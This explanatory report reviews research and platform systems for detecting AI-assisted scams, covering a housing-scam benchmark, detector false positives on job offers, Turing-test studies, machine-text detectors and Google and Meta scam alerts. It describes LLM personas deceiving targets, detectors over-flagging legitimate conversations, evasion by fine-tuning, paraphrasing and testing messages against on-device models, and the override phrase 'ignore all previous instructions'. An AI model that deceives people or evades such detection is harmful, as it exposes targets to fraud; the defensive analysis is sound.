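The detector assesses each conversation at up to five checkpoints, one after each of the contact's messages. It receives the public records, the conversation so far and its earlier answers. It then selects whether the renter should continue, verify something, receive a warning or stop, and names any suspected failure. Every choice except "continue" counts as an intervention, and "stop" also ends the test of that conversation.

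The pre-request measure compares the turn of the first intervention, t(def), with the turn of the harmful request, t(req):

PRI = 1 if t(def) < t(req), and 0 otherwise

If the detector advises the renter at turn 6 to verify Maya's claim, PRI is 1. If it waits until turn 8, PRI is 0, even though the renter has not yet paid and could still benefit. PhishSim's outside step would allow a later deadline.

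The measure also gives full credit for a warning given before there is any evidence of a problem. A detector that always answered "verify" at the first message would get a perfect score on the scams. Only its results on legitimate conversations would show that it wasn't distinguishing them from scams.

| Model | Scams with an intervention (of 240) | Before the request | Right failure named at first intervention | Legitimate cases with an intervention (of 60) |
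|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (24.2%) | 50 | 28 | 19 (31.7%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 (50.0%) | 120 | 107 | 1 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 133 (55.4%) | 133 | 82 | 12 (20.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 (96.3%) | 231 | 195 | 1 (1.7%) |

Qwen answered "continue" every time, so its perfect record on legitimate conversations doesn't show that it can tell them from scams. Llama intervened in a larger share of the legitimate conversations than of the scams, so it did slightly worse than chance. It also reacted to style, intervening in 32.5 per cent of the suspicious-sounding scams and 17.5 per cent of the neutral ones, although the facts were the same.

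No model explicitly endorsed a harmful request. Xu and colleagues distinguish this from protection, because Qwen endorsed nothing harmful but never helped the renter.

Of 542 interventions in scams, 534 came before the harmful request, and Llama made the other eight. The models differed mainly in whether they intervened at all, so the results are of little use for comparing their timing.

The official payment site may explain many of the misses. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in all 60 conversations with an unauthorised payment path, but in only 60 of the other 180 scams. GPT-4o intervened in 59 of the 60 and 74 of the 180. These models may reasonably have treated paying a real landlord through its real website as safe. Claude intervened in 171 of the 180, so it was either better at checking the records or more likely to advise caution about any discrepancy.

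### The right warning for the wrong reason

Claude intervened in 51 of the 60 conversations where the contact did not control the property, but identified that problem in only 16 of them. For the other three kinds of scam, it identified the right problem in 179 of 180 conversations. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of the conversations where the contact did not control the property, and never identified the right problem.

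A wrong explanation can lead the renter to check the wrong thing. If the detector tells the renter to confirm that Maya works for Northwood, the renter may phone Northwood, learn that she does, and pay with more confidence. It would have been useful to ask whether Maya's team handles Unit 4B.

However, some of Claude's "wrong" answers may be defensible. Xu and colleagues say that the unit record contradicts Maya's claim to handle the unit, but elsewhere they say that it "does not establish" her control, which sounds more like insufficient verification. In the version they label as insufficient verification, the official record contradicts Maya's claim that the application has final approval. A careful reader might therefore swap the two labels. The researchers leave independent annotation to future work, so there is no measure of how well people would agree on the labels.

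### Fewer interventions with the full transcript

Xu and colleagues also gave each model the finished conversation in a single prompt. Most models intervened less often, even though the prompt contained all the evidence.

| Model | Intervened live (of 240) | Intervened with full transcript | Right failure at first live intervention | Right failure with full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
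| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 0 | 28 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 31 | 107 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 133 | 67 | 82 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 231 | 174 | 195 | 152 |

The two tests differ in several ways, so the gap has no single cause. A live detector has up to five chances to intervene and needs to do so only once. Its prompt includes its own earlier answers, so a suspicion at turn 6 may influence the answer at turn 8. It also has less of the conversation at first.

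Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. At its last live checkpoint, when it usually had nearly the entire conversation, Claude still named the right failure in 191 cases, compared with 152 from the full transcript. The live prompts also included Claude's earlier answers and repeated the questions. Removing the earlier answers from the live prompts, or asking about the finished transcript five times, could separate these effects.

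The last two columns also count answers slightly differently. A live answer counts only if the model intervened, whereas a full-transcript answer counts even if the model told the renter to continue. This favours GPT-4o, which often named the right failure when given the full transcript but recommended no action. It also named a failure in all 60 legitimate conversations. Guessing at random among the four failures would give the right answer in about 60 of the 240 scams, so GPT-4o's 119 correct answers are less impressive than they look.

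### The same models on job offers

The low false-positive rates did not carry over to job offers, the setting closest to LinkedIn. Xu and colleagues tested this setting on a smaller set of 80 fraudulent and 20 legitimate job-search conversations.

| Share with an intervention | Housing scams | Legitimate housing | Job scams | Legitimate job offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 80% |
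| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 2% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% | 95% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% | 96% | 85% |

Claude intervened in 77 of the 80 job scams and 17 of the 20 legitimate offers. Its precision was therefore 77/94, or 0.82, barely above the 0.80 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Qwen never intervened in housing conversations but did in most job conversations, both scams and legitimate offers. A platform could not use a false-positive rate from one setting to predict the rate in another.

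Claude intervened in 17 of the 20 legitimate offers when it judged each turn, but in only one when it had the whole conversation. Its early doubts may have been reasonable, because a recruiter who has just made contact has had little chance to prove the offer is legitimate.

The scoring makes some of these interventions look more disruptive than they were, because it counts advice to verify an employer as a false alarm, just like an instruction to stop. The US Federal Trade Commission gives job seekers similar advice about checking employers, and an honest recruiter loses little if an applicant phones the company. Separate rates for "verify", "warn" and "stop" would show whether Claude was mostly suggesting routine checks or scaring people away from real jobs.

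People might learn to ignore advice that appears in nearly every conversation, even if most of it suggests routine checks. The advice was also often imprecise. No model identified the right failure in any of the 20 job scams where the contact had no control over the advertised position.

### What the housing benchmark leaves out

The false-positive rates for housing come from only 60 legitimate conversations, three from each family. With one false alarm in 60, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 9 per cent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because conversations from the same family are so similar. Xu and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families, which gives an interval of 0 to 5 per cent for Claude. But resampling works poorly when there are very few errors. It gives Qwen an interval of 0 to 0 per cent, although a detector with a true rate of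 5 per cent would have no false alarms in 60 independent conversations about one time in twenty. A difference of a few percentage points would matter on a service that checks millions of chats.

The contacts also send the same messages whatever the detector recommends, and the renter never acts on the advice. A real renter might ask Maya why another team is responsible for the unit, and a real attacker might reply with a forged letter. The benchmark can measure whether the detector gives advice, but not whether the renter would still trust that advice after the attacker's reply or whether it would prevent the payment.

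A program assembled the conversations from a fixed plan for each family. No LLM wrote them, although the paper's title refers to "AI-Generated Social Engineering". This method lets the researchers control exactly when each piece of evidence appears, which a fair test of timing requires. It also makes the conversations much more uniform than real ones, and the results may depend on details of the 20 plans.

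The benchmark differs from social media most in having public records. A detector can discover that Maya's team doesn't handle Unit 4B because the benchmark supplies a list of who does. On a dating app, no register shows whether a stranger is really a widowed surgeon working abroad. A platform might be able to check a recruiter's employer or a payment site, but many personal claims used to build trust have no official record. For those claims, the detector would have to rely on the conversation or advise the target to seek proof.

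Four of the five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their low intervention rates are weak evidence about current models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer, did much better on housing scams but raised false alarms on job offers, so using a more recent model does not necessarily solve the problem.

### Whether a warning changes anything

Even a timely and accurate warning helps only if the target heeds it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested how warnings affect suspicion in a simulated phone scam. Their 98 participants listened to a caller who claimed to be a prosecutor, and read the same words as text. One group received no warnings, and a second received one warning when the caller asked for financial information. A third received a warning at each of five stages, and each warning predicted what the caller would say next.

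| Average suspicion | Warning at each stage | Single warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller introduces a fake case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| 2. The caller explains the target's supposed involvement | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| 3. The caller sets up a recorded investigation | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| 4. The caller asks for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| 5. The caller announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

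The three groups differed significantly only at the last two stages (p = 0.039 and 0.024). Neither result would pass a strict correction for testing five stages, which requires p < 0.01. Kim and colleagues conclude that repeated warnings raised suspicion more than a single one, but the warned groups differed by only 0.27 and 0.10 points at those two stages. With about 33 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The data offer some support for warning people, but little evidence that five warnings work better than one.

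The participants also knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer, and they had no money at risk. Someone who has chatted happily with an online partner for weeks may react differently to a warning about that person. Kim and colleagues note that scammers can neutralise warnings, for example by answering an alert about a fake prosecutor with forged court documents.

Chen and colleagues point out that people who recognise phishing may still click, disclose information or pay. They cite an experiment with AI-run voice calls in which about half of the participants disclosed sensitive information, including a third despite a clear warning.

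## Whether detecting the machine helps to detect the attack

A platform could also look for signs that a chatbot is writing, whatever the sender's intent. An account that presents itself as a widowed surgeon but runs on an LLM is deceptive from its first message. A detector that recognised the chatbot then could warn the target during the trust-building phase, when there is no harmful request to find. It could also catch the dating-app personas, which never needed to make a harmful request.

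This works only if a few short, informal messages are enough to recognise a chatbot, and if honest people rarely send machine-written text.

### People do no better than guessing

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had judges text with a person and a chatbot side by side and decide which was the person. Their first two studies, released in 2025, set a five-minute limit and covered 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Games in a third study ran for 15 minutes. Some chatbots had instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that judges could recognise an obvious machine.

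| Chatbot | Minutes | Judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 5 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% |

An attacker will almost always give the model a persona, so the persona rows matter most here. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They evidently noticed a difference between the two but misread it. Judges who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots frequently were no more accurate.

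The judges also had an advantage over a scammer's target, because they knew that one of the two they were talking to was a machine. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people would send such messages to someone they believed was a recruiter. Nobody had warned the participants in the week-long WhatsApp study that they might be talking to a machine, and they kept trusting the LLM despite its mistakes.

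Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better because models have had less Finnish text to learn from. In 36 games against ChatGPT 5.2, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. With only 33 decided games, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. Judges who relied on language, most often taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, were wrong more often than right.

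### The signal that people miss

People may fail to recognise a machine's text because it no longer differs from a person's, or because they overlook the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,824 people, who compared written answers to questions about short stories. They found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors still separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, which means much of the difference remained. An attacker could remove some of it by telling the language model to make typing errors.

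*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human in 89 per cent of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the original human judges. Personas misled Claude much as they misled people. Its accuracy fell from 96 per cent when the machine had no persona to 59 per cent when it had one, while GPTZero's stayed about the same.

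A platform has no matching human conversation to compare with a suspect one, so it must classify each conversation separately. GPTZero was 77 per cent accurate at this task. If it makes mistakes equally often on people and machines, and one conversation in ten involves a chatbot, nearly three in four of the conversations it flags would involve no chatbot. The transcripts may also be easier to classify than ordinary chat, because many judges were trying to expose the machine.

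### How short messages defeat detectors

Many detectors measure how predictable each token is to a language model and average the result. An average over few tokens varies more, so short human texts cross the alarm threshold by chance more often. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the false-positive rate at n tokens when developers set the threshold on texts of n₀ tokens and the average score of human text doesn't depend on length:

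FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

If a threshold is set for a target rate of 5 per cent at 200 tokens, the rate rises to 36 per cent for a text of ten tokens, which is about the length of "Hi James, how was your weekend?" The calculation is 1 − Φ(z√(10/200)), or 1 − Φ(0.37), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for the 5 per cent target.

The researchers then tested Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions.

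| Tokens | Human text flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | Machine text caught, threshold set for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 20 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

Setting a separate threshold for each length brings false positives back to about 5 per cent, but the detector then misses nearly nine in ten of the shortest machine-written texts. The texts were encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, so the figures for chat could differ.

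Detectors trained on social media do better. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues had LLMs imitate real Reddit and Telegram users and trained detectors on the imitations (*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, 2026). Their best detector had an AUC of 0.92 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 on messages of over 150. Its AUC fell to 0.71 on messages from real Twitter bots that it had not been trained on.

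Averaging the scores of all an account's messages greatly improved detection. With 20 messages per account, one detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the Twitter accounts. A platform could pool an account's opening messages to 20 strangers, perhaps before the account had asked any of them for anything. But these bots were easy cases, since earlier researchers had found them through messages in which they revealed themselves, and they predate current models. Averaging also reduces only random errors. If a detector consistently scores a person's style as machine-written, averaging 20 messages will make the false result look more certain.

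### Rewriting works for attackers and against honest users

An attacker can make machine-written text much harder to detect at little cost. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated short posts in the style of X. GPTZero classified posts with 94.5 per cent accuracy when half were written by people and half by GPT-4o. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real posts, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning cost at most $26 for any model they tried. Even a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's output reached only 71.6 per cent.

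An even simpler way to weaken a detector is to paraphrase the text. *ARB* (2026) cites an experiment in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered trained detectors' accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a detector's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 when researchers paraphrased both the human and the machine documents. The paraphrasing model's style had largely replaced the original writer's. Something similar may happen on a service where honest users and scammers both polish their messages with an LLM.

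In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, GPTZero was 68.7 per cent accurate on an even mix of human posts and GPT-4o's rewrites of them. It was 97 per cent accurate when the machine-written posts came from another model, so it wrongly flagged at most about 6 per cent of the human posts in that test. If the human posts were similar in both tests, it must have flagged roughly 40 per cent of the rewrites. An honest user who tidied up their own posts with GPT-4o would then run about the same risk of being flagged with each post.

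### Finding the account instead of the text

A platform can also examine how an account behaves, but reply times are a weak clue because software can imitate them. In *Time to Talk* (2025), LLMs joined people in a party game played over group chat. Their timing resembled the human players', though it varied less. But a classifier that used only the content of messages told LLMs from people with an F1 of 0.98.

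Mouse data may be harder to fake. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) examines AI agents that operate a web browser. Mouse movements and clicks were more useful for detecting the agents than pauses during model processing, which the researchers had expected to reveal them. The agents held the mouse button down for almost exactly the same time at every click. These traces come from the automation software, so a worker who pastes an LLM's replies into the chat by hand would not leave them.

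Links between accounts can expose a whole operation. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) sets out a test for four accounts that wrote 32 per cent of the comments on a social network for AI agents. If the accounts act independently, the gaps between their comments on the same post should follow an exponential distribution, in which longer gaps are increasingly rare. A shared script would make the gaps cluster around one value. *TeleTwin* (2026) reviews other methods, which connect accounts that share unusually similar content or act at nearly the same moment. An LLM can reword a script for every target, so matching by wording alone will miss some connections.

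Such links show that accounts belong together whether people or LLMs write the messages, so they could also help against scam compounds, where a machine-text detector may find nothing. But recruiters also send similar messages to many strangers, so they could be flagged too. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that tests of bot detectors often inflate scores by comparing bots with randomly chosen people, and recommends comparing them with honest users who post as often as bots do.

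### What a perfect detector of machine text would get wrong

Suppose strangers start 1,000 conversations on a service and ten of them are attacks. An LLM writes or polishes the messages in six of the attacks and in a fifth of the honest conversations. This invented example illustrates what would happen if a platform treated machine text as proof of an attack and had a detector that never confused machine text with human text.

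| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's own words** | 792 correctly left alone | 4 attacks missed |
| **Machine-written or polished** | 198 wrongly flagged | 6 attacks caught |

The platform would be wrong about 198 of the 204 conversations it flagged. Those 198 could involve people such as a job seeker who translates her messages or a recruiter who has ChatGPT correct his grammar, or a shop's openly automated help account. The four missed attacks would come from scammers who type their own messages.

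AI companies have caught scammers using their models, and many of these were people who had ChatGPT translate or draft their messages. A text detector might flag those messages, but it couldn't distinguish the scammers from honest people who use ChatGPT the same way.

The value of a flag depends on how much more common machine text is in attacks than in honest conversations:

odds of an attack after a flag = odds before × (share of attacks with machine text / share of honest conversations with machine text)

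In the example, the odds that a flagged conversation is an attack are 1/99 × 0.6/0.2, or 1/33. The flag triples the odds, which makes it useful alongside other evidence. If 60 per cent of honest conversations also contained machine text, the flag would provide no information.

Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others, according to Dawkins and colleagues, who point out that LLMs help people who are not fluent in a language. Trokhymovych and colleagues say their detectors should not be used to ban accounts automatically.

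### Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The EU postponed other parts of the Act but not this one (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

The article also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *AI Act update*, a guide from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Marks made through word choice are of limited use in chat. Janga and Zhan note that tests for them also lose power as texts get shorter.

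California's bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break the law. The law applies more clearly to dating personas that sell coins than to a fake recruiter who wants an ID scan. It places no duty on platforms.

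A scammer who already risks prosecution for fraud has little reason to obey either law, since disclosing the chatbot could ruin the scam. But a platform can require similar disclosure in its own terms and remove an unlabelled chatbot without having to prove what the operator wanted from the target. The platform would still need evidence that software runs the account, and the account's behaviour is better evidence of this than polished prose.

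Labels would also let the platform exclude openly automated accounts from the 198 wrongly flagged conversations. They would not help people who polish their own messages, because their accounts are not automated and so need no label.

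## Detection in messaging apps and on phones

Google and Meta run detectors that look for signs of a scam in people's private chats, whether a person or a chatbot is writing. Neither company appears to have published how many scams its detectors catch or how many harmless chats they flag.

| System | What it checks | Where it runs | Default | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Messages | Texts from people outside the user's contacts | On the phone, with an optional cloud check | On, except for the cloud check | A scam warning, with options to dismiss it or to report and block the sender |
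| Android chat notifications | New notifications from other companies' chat apps | On the phone | On | A "Likely scam" label and safety tips |
| Messenger | Chats with new contacts | On the phone, with an optional AI review elsewhere | Reports differ | A warning and an offer of the review |
| WhatsApp | Messages from people outside the user's contacts | On the phone | Off | A paused chat and details about the sender |

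### Google's two detectors

Google introduced Scam Detection in its Messages app in March 2025. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that it keeps checking after a conversation has started, unlike an ordinary spam filter. By early 2026 it covered more than 20 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. On some recent phones in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, it uses a version of Google's Gemini model that runs on the phone. Google says this version is better at recognising fake job offers and romance-baiting, which general safety filters missed almost entirely when Gressel and colleagues tested them.

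The app also uses evidence other than a message's wording. Google lists the sender's reputation as one factor in its spam filter. If a message contains a link, the app uploads the link to check whether it is malicious. Google may also briefly process unencrypted messages on its own servers.

In October 2026 Google began to roll out an optional Enhanced Protection mode, which sends the context of chats with unknown senders to Gemini models in the cloud (Li, 2026, *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*). Google says that it encrypts the data and that nobody else, not even Google, can access them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The cloud's advantage is that it can run larger models than a phone can. In the housing benchmark of Xu and colleagues, the smallest models caught the fewest scams, though newer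 small models may do better.

Google's other detector covers other companies' apps, such as WhatsApp and Signal. Android Authority reported its arrival on Google's Pixel phones in November 2025. Simons (2026) reports in *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* that eight other phone makers, including Motorola and Xiaomi, are due to add it. According to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*, the detector analyses only new notifications and gives no alerts while the user is in the chat app.

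### Meta's two detectors

Messenger checks chats for scams in two steps. If a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, the user gets a warning and can send recent messages for an AI review. If the review also finds a likely scam, Messenger suggests blocking or reporting the account. Meta (2026) announced in March that it was extending this feature to more countries. The first check runs on the phone, but messages sent for review lose their end-to-end encryption, according to the news site CyberMaterial. CyberMaterial also reports that users have to turn the feature on, whereas the security company Bitdefender reports that it is on by default.

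Meta began testing WhatsApp's Scam Alert in August 2026 and finished rolling it out on 8 December, according to *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning* (Starks, 2026). Users who turn it on download a small model that uses a conversation's language and structure to estimate whether it is a scam. In a technical description of Scam Alert, Meta (2026) says it trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported. The model may therefore be worse at detecting scams that victims never recognised.

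When Scam Alert flags a chat, it pauses it before the user can type. It shows where the sender is messaging from and any groups the two people share, then lets the user continue or block and report the sender. These details could help a target check part of the sender's story. For example, a user might question a recruiter who claims to work nearby but is messaging from another country.

### What encryption leaves to work with

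WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decode the messages. A detector on Meta's servers, which pass the messages on, would have no readable text to analyse. Instagram is now different. *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Meta had announced it would end support for end-to-end encrypted direct messages there on 8 May 2026.

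A model on the phone can check encrypted messages because the phone has already decoded them. But Meta's design also keeps the result on the phone, so Meta does not learn that Scam Alert flagged a chat unless the user reports it. A scammer could set off warnings on 500 phones and keep writing to new targets if none of those users reported the chat.

User reports give Meta text that it could not otherwise read. When someone reports an encrypted Messenger chat, the app forwards recent messages to Meta for review, according to Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*. Meta can then act against the account, which would protect other people. However, the target first has to suspect something, and in a long romance scam the recent messages may not include the weeks of trust-building that came before.

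Platforms can use account data even when no user has reported anything. *Facebook Announces Messenger Security Features that Don't Compromise Privacy* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a Facebook spokesperson describing detection based on who messages whom, when and how often. According to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*, WhatsApp uses machine learning to find fake accounts and bulk messaging, and bans tens of millions of accounts a month.

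Such signals can help before anyone has sent a message. Facebook is testing alerts on friend requests, based on signs such as few mutual friends or a profile location in a different country. But someone who has just moved abroad would show the same signs. Meta also acknowledges that scammers may not misuse an account straight away, which gives the account time to look ordinary.

### The objection to scanning on the phone

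Critics of scanning private messages argue that encryption protects people less if software on their phones analyses the messages they receive. The company that provides the software could later change it, by choice or under government pressure, to look for things other than scams or to report what it finds. Scanning also affects the sender, who has not agreed to it.

Meta designed Scam Alert to make such changes hard to hide. Before releasing a version of the model, Meta publishes that version's digital fingerprint in a public log whose entries nobody can alter. Another company, Cloudflare, signs the fingerprint, and the phone refuses any model that fails the checks. Phones also request the model anonymously, so Meta cannot send a special version to a particular person. Outside researchers can examine the model.

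Meta receives only approximate totals of how many warnings appeared and what users did next. Random noise in the totals prevents them from revealing anything meaningful about any one person.

These measures protect better against secret changes than open ones. A government could require Meta by law to publish a model with a different purpose, and the log would record the change but not prevent it. The protection also depends on researchers continuing to examine new versions.

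On-device detection also lets attackers test their messages before using them. An attacker could turn on Scam Alert on a spare phone, send it messages from an unknown number, and have an LLM reword them until no warning appeared. Keeping the model's details secret would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the phone. Meta plans to reward outside researchers who find systematic ways to evade the model, which may help the company respond to evasion faster.

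### Trust can turn the detector off

Google Messages and WhatsApp check only messages from people outside the user's contacts. This avoids false alarms about friends and relatives. But a target who has chatted with a scammer for weeks may well save the number. The checks would then presumably stop, perhaps before the first request for money.

Users can also turn off warnings for a particular chat. If someone marks a WhatsApp chat as trusted, Scam Alert will never flag it again. Choosing "Not a scam" on a Pixel notification temporarily turns off detection for that conversation. An attacker who can persuade someone to make a fake investment can probably persuade them to dismiss a warning, for instance by complaining that the app flags everyone.

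### When the conversation moves to another app

Scams often begin on another platform and continue in a private WhatsApp chat, according to Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp is testing a new warning for scam messages* (2026). This splits the evidence between the two platforms.

If Chasity, the fake recruiter from SEConvo, had moved James to WhatsApp after he gave her his phone number, LinkedIn would have her praise and her request for a CV and contact details, while WhatsApp would have her request for an ID scan and the reassurance that followed. Neither service could compare the final request with everything she had said about the job, or detect the whole progression from a phone number to passwords. If James had saved her number before she wrote, WhatsApp's detector would not check her messages.

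Evidence about the account is also lost when a conversation moves from LinkedIn to WhatsApp. LinkedIn can check whether a recruiter has a verified work email address, but a WhatsApp number has no such verification. LinkedIn may also close Chasity's account after other people report her, but this doesn't affect her WhatsApp chat with James.

Software on the phone is better placed to follow a conversation that moves from one app to another, since Google's notification detector covers several apps. But Google describes the detector as checking new notifications and does not mention connecting a person's messages across apps. To do that, the phone would have to work out that two accounts belong to the same person and keep a history of both chats, which would raise further privacy concerns.

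### How many warnings would be right

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a share p of conversations are attacks, and a detector has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The best result in the housing benchmark was a recall of 96.3 per cent with a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with those rates would catch 963 of the 1,000 attacks in a million conversations, but it would also flag about 17,000 harmless ones. Only about 5 per cent of its warnings would be right.

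Now suppose that the detector checks only chats that users have reported, and that one in 20 of these is an attack.

| In a million conversations | 1 in 1,000 is an attack | 1 in 20 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Attacks caught | 963 | 48,150 |
| False alarms | 16,983 | 16,150 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 5.4% | 74.9% |

Both columns use the same detector. This is the main statistical argument for checking only strangers' messages or waiting until a user reports a chat.

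Both base rates are assumptions, and the detector's scores come from a small simulated test with 60 legitimate conversations. The 95 per cent interval for its false-positive rate is 0.3 to 9 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 24 per cent of warnings would be correct at the low end of that interval and 1 per cent at the high end. The same model intervened in 85 per cent of legitimate job offers. With that false-positive rate and the same attack rate, only about one warning in 880 would be correct.

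If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent for half of its warnings to be right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher than this, it would have to be tested on about 3,000 independent legitimate conversations without a single false alarm, which is 50 times as many as the benchmark contains.

A second check, like the one Messenger offers, could remove most false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 927 of the 963 attacks and only 289 of the 16,983 false alarms, so 76 per cent of the remaining warnings would be right. The two models' mistakes would probably not be fully independent, since both might flag an honest but pushy recruiter. Messenger also runs its second check only if the user agrees to send the messages.

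### What the companies' figures measure

Google says Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. This total includes everything Android blocked and every alert it showed, so it would rise if the system flagged more harmless messages. It also doesn't separate calls from texts, or conversational scams from ordinary spam.

Google also cites a YouGov survey it commissioned, in which Android users were 58 per cent more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts in the previous week. The gap could reflect better filtering, but also differences in who buys each phone or whom scammers target. People who received scam texts but didn't recognise them would also have reported none.

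Google has also funded phone comparisons by Leviathan Security Group, including one in 2025 that scored phones on built-in security features and "anti-fraud efficacy". The announcement *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) cites a more recent evaluation to support its claim that Android has the highest level of built-in scam protection. A ranking of phones does not measure a detector's recall or false-positive rate on conversations.

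Meta plans to estimate false alarms from how often users trust a sender after a warning. This will count the most convincing scams as false alarms, because targets who still believe the attacker will also choose to trust the chat. Meta also cannot tell from the number of warnings how many scams the model missed.

### Whether people heed the warnings

Google reports that its alerts have helped people be more cautious on the phone and avoid scams. It bases this on its own research and a survey of people who tested the call detector, but gives no numbers. It also cites Majik B., an IT professional who received a call that seemed to come from his bank. A scam warning made him pause, hang up and check his bank's app, where he found no fraudulent charge. The example shows how a warning can work, but Google had good reason to choose a successful case.

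Neither company appears to have published a field trial that compares people who received warnings with similar people who did not. Meta's totals could show how often users block a sender after a warning, but not how many would have blocked the sender without one.

In the experiments with scam calls, warnings raised suspicion somewhat, but some people still disclosed information. On a real service, people may also learn to ignore warnings if 19 out of 20 are wrong. Starks points out that scammers add to the confusion by sending fake fraud alerts.

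### Platforms' legal duties

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, services that let users contact one another have had to assess the risk of fraud and take proportionate measures against it since March 2025. The Act exempts SMS and email, and the regulator's codes of practice cannot recommend automated analysis of the content of private messages.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to let people report illegal material, which can include fraud. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk of such material spreading. Private messaging falls outside the Act's definition of an online platform, so the duty to reduce risk applies more clearly to a fake advertisement or public profile than to the private chat that follows.
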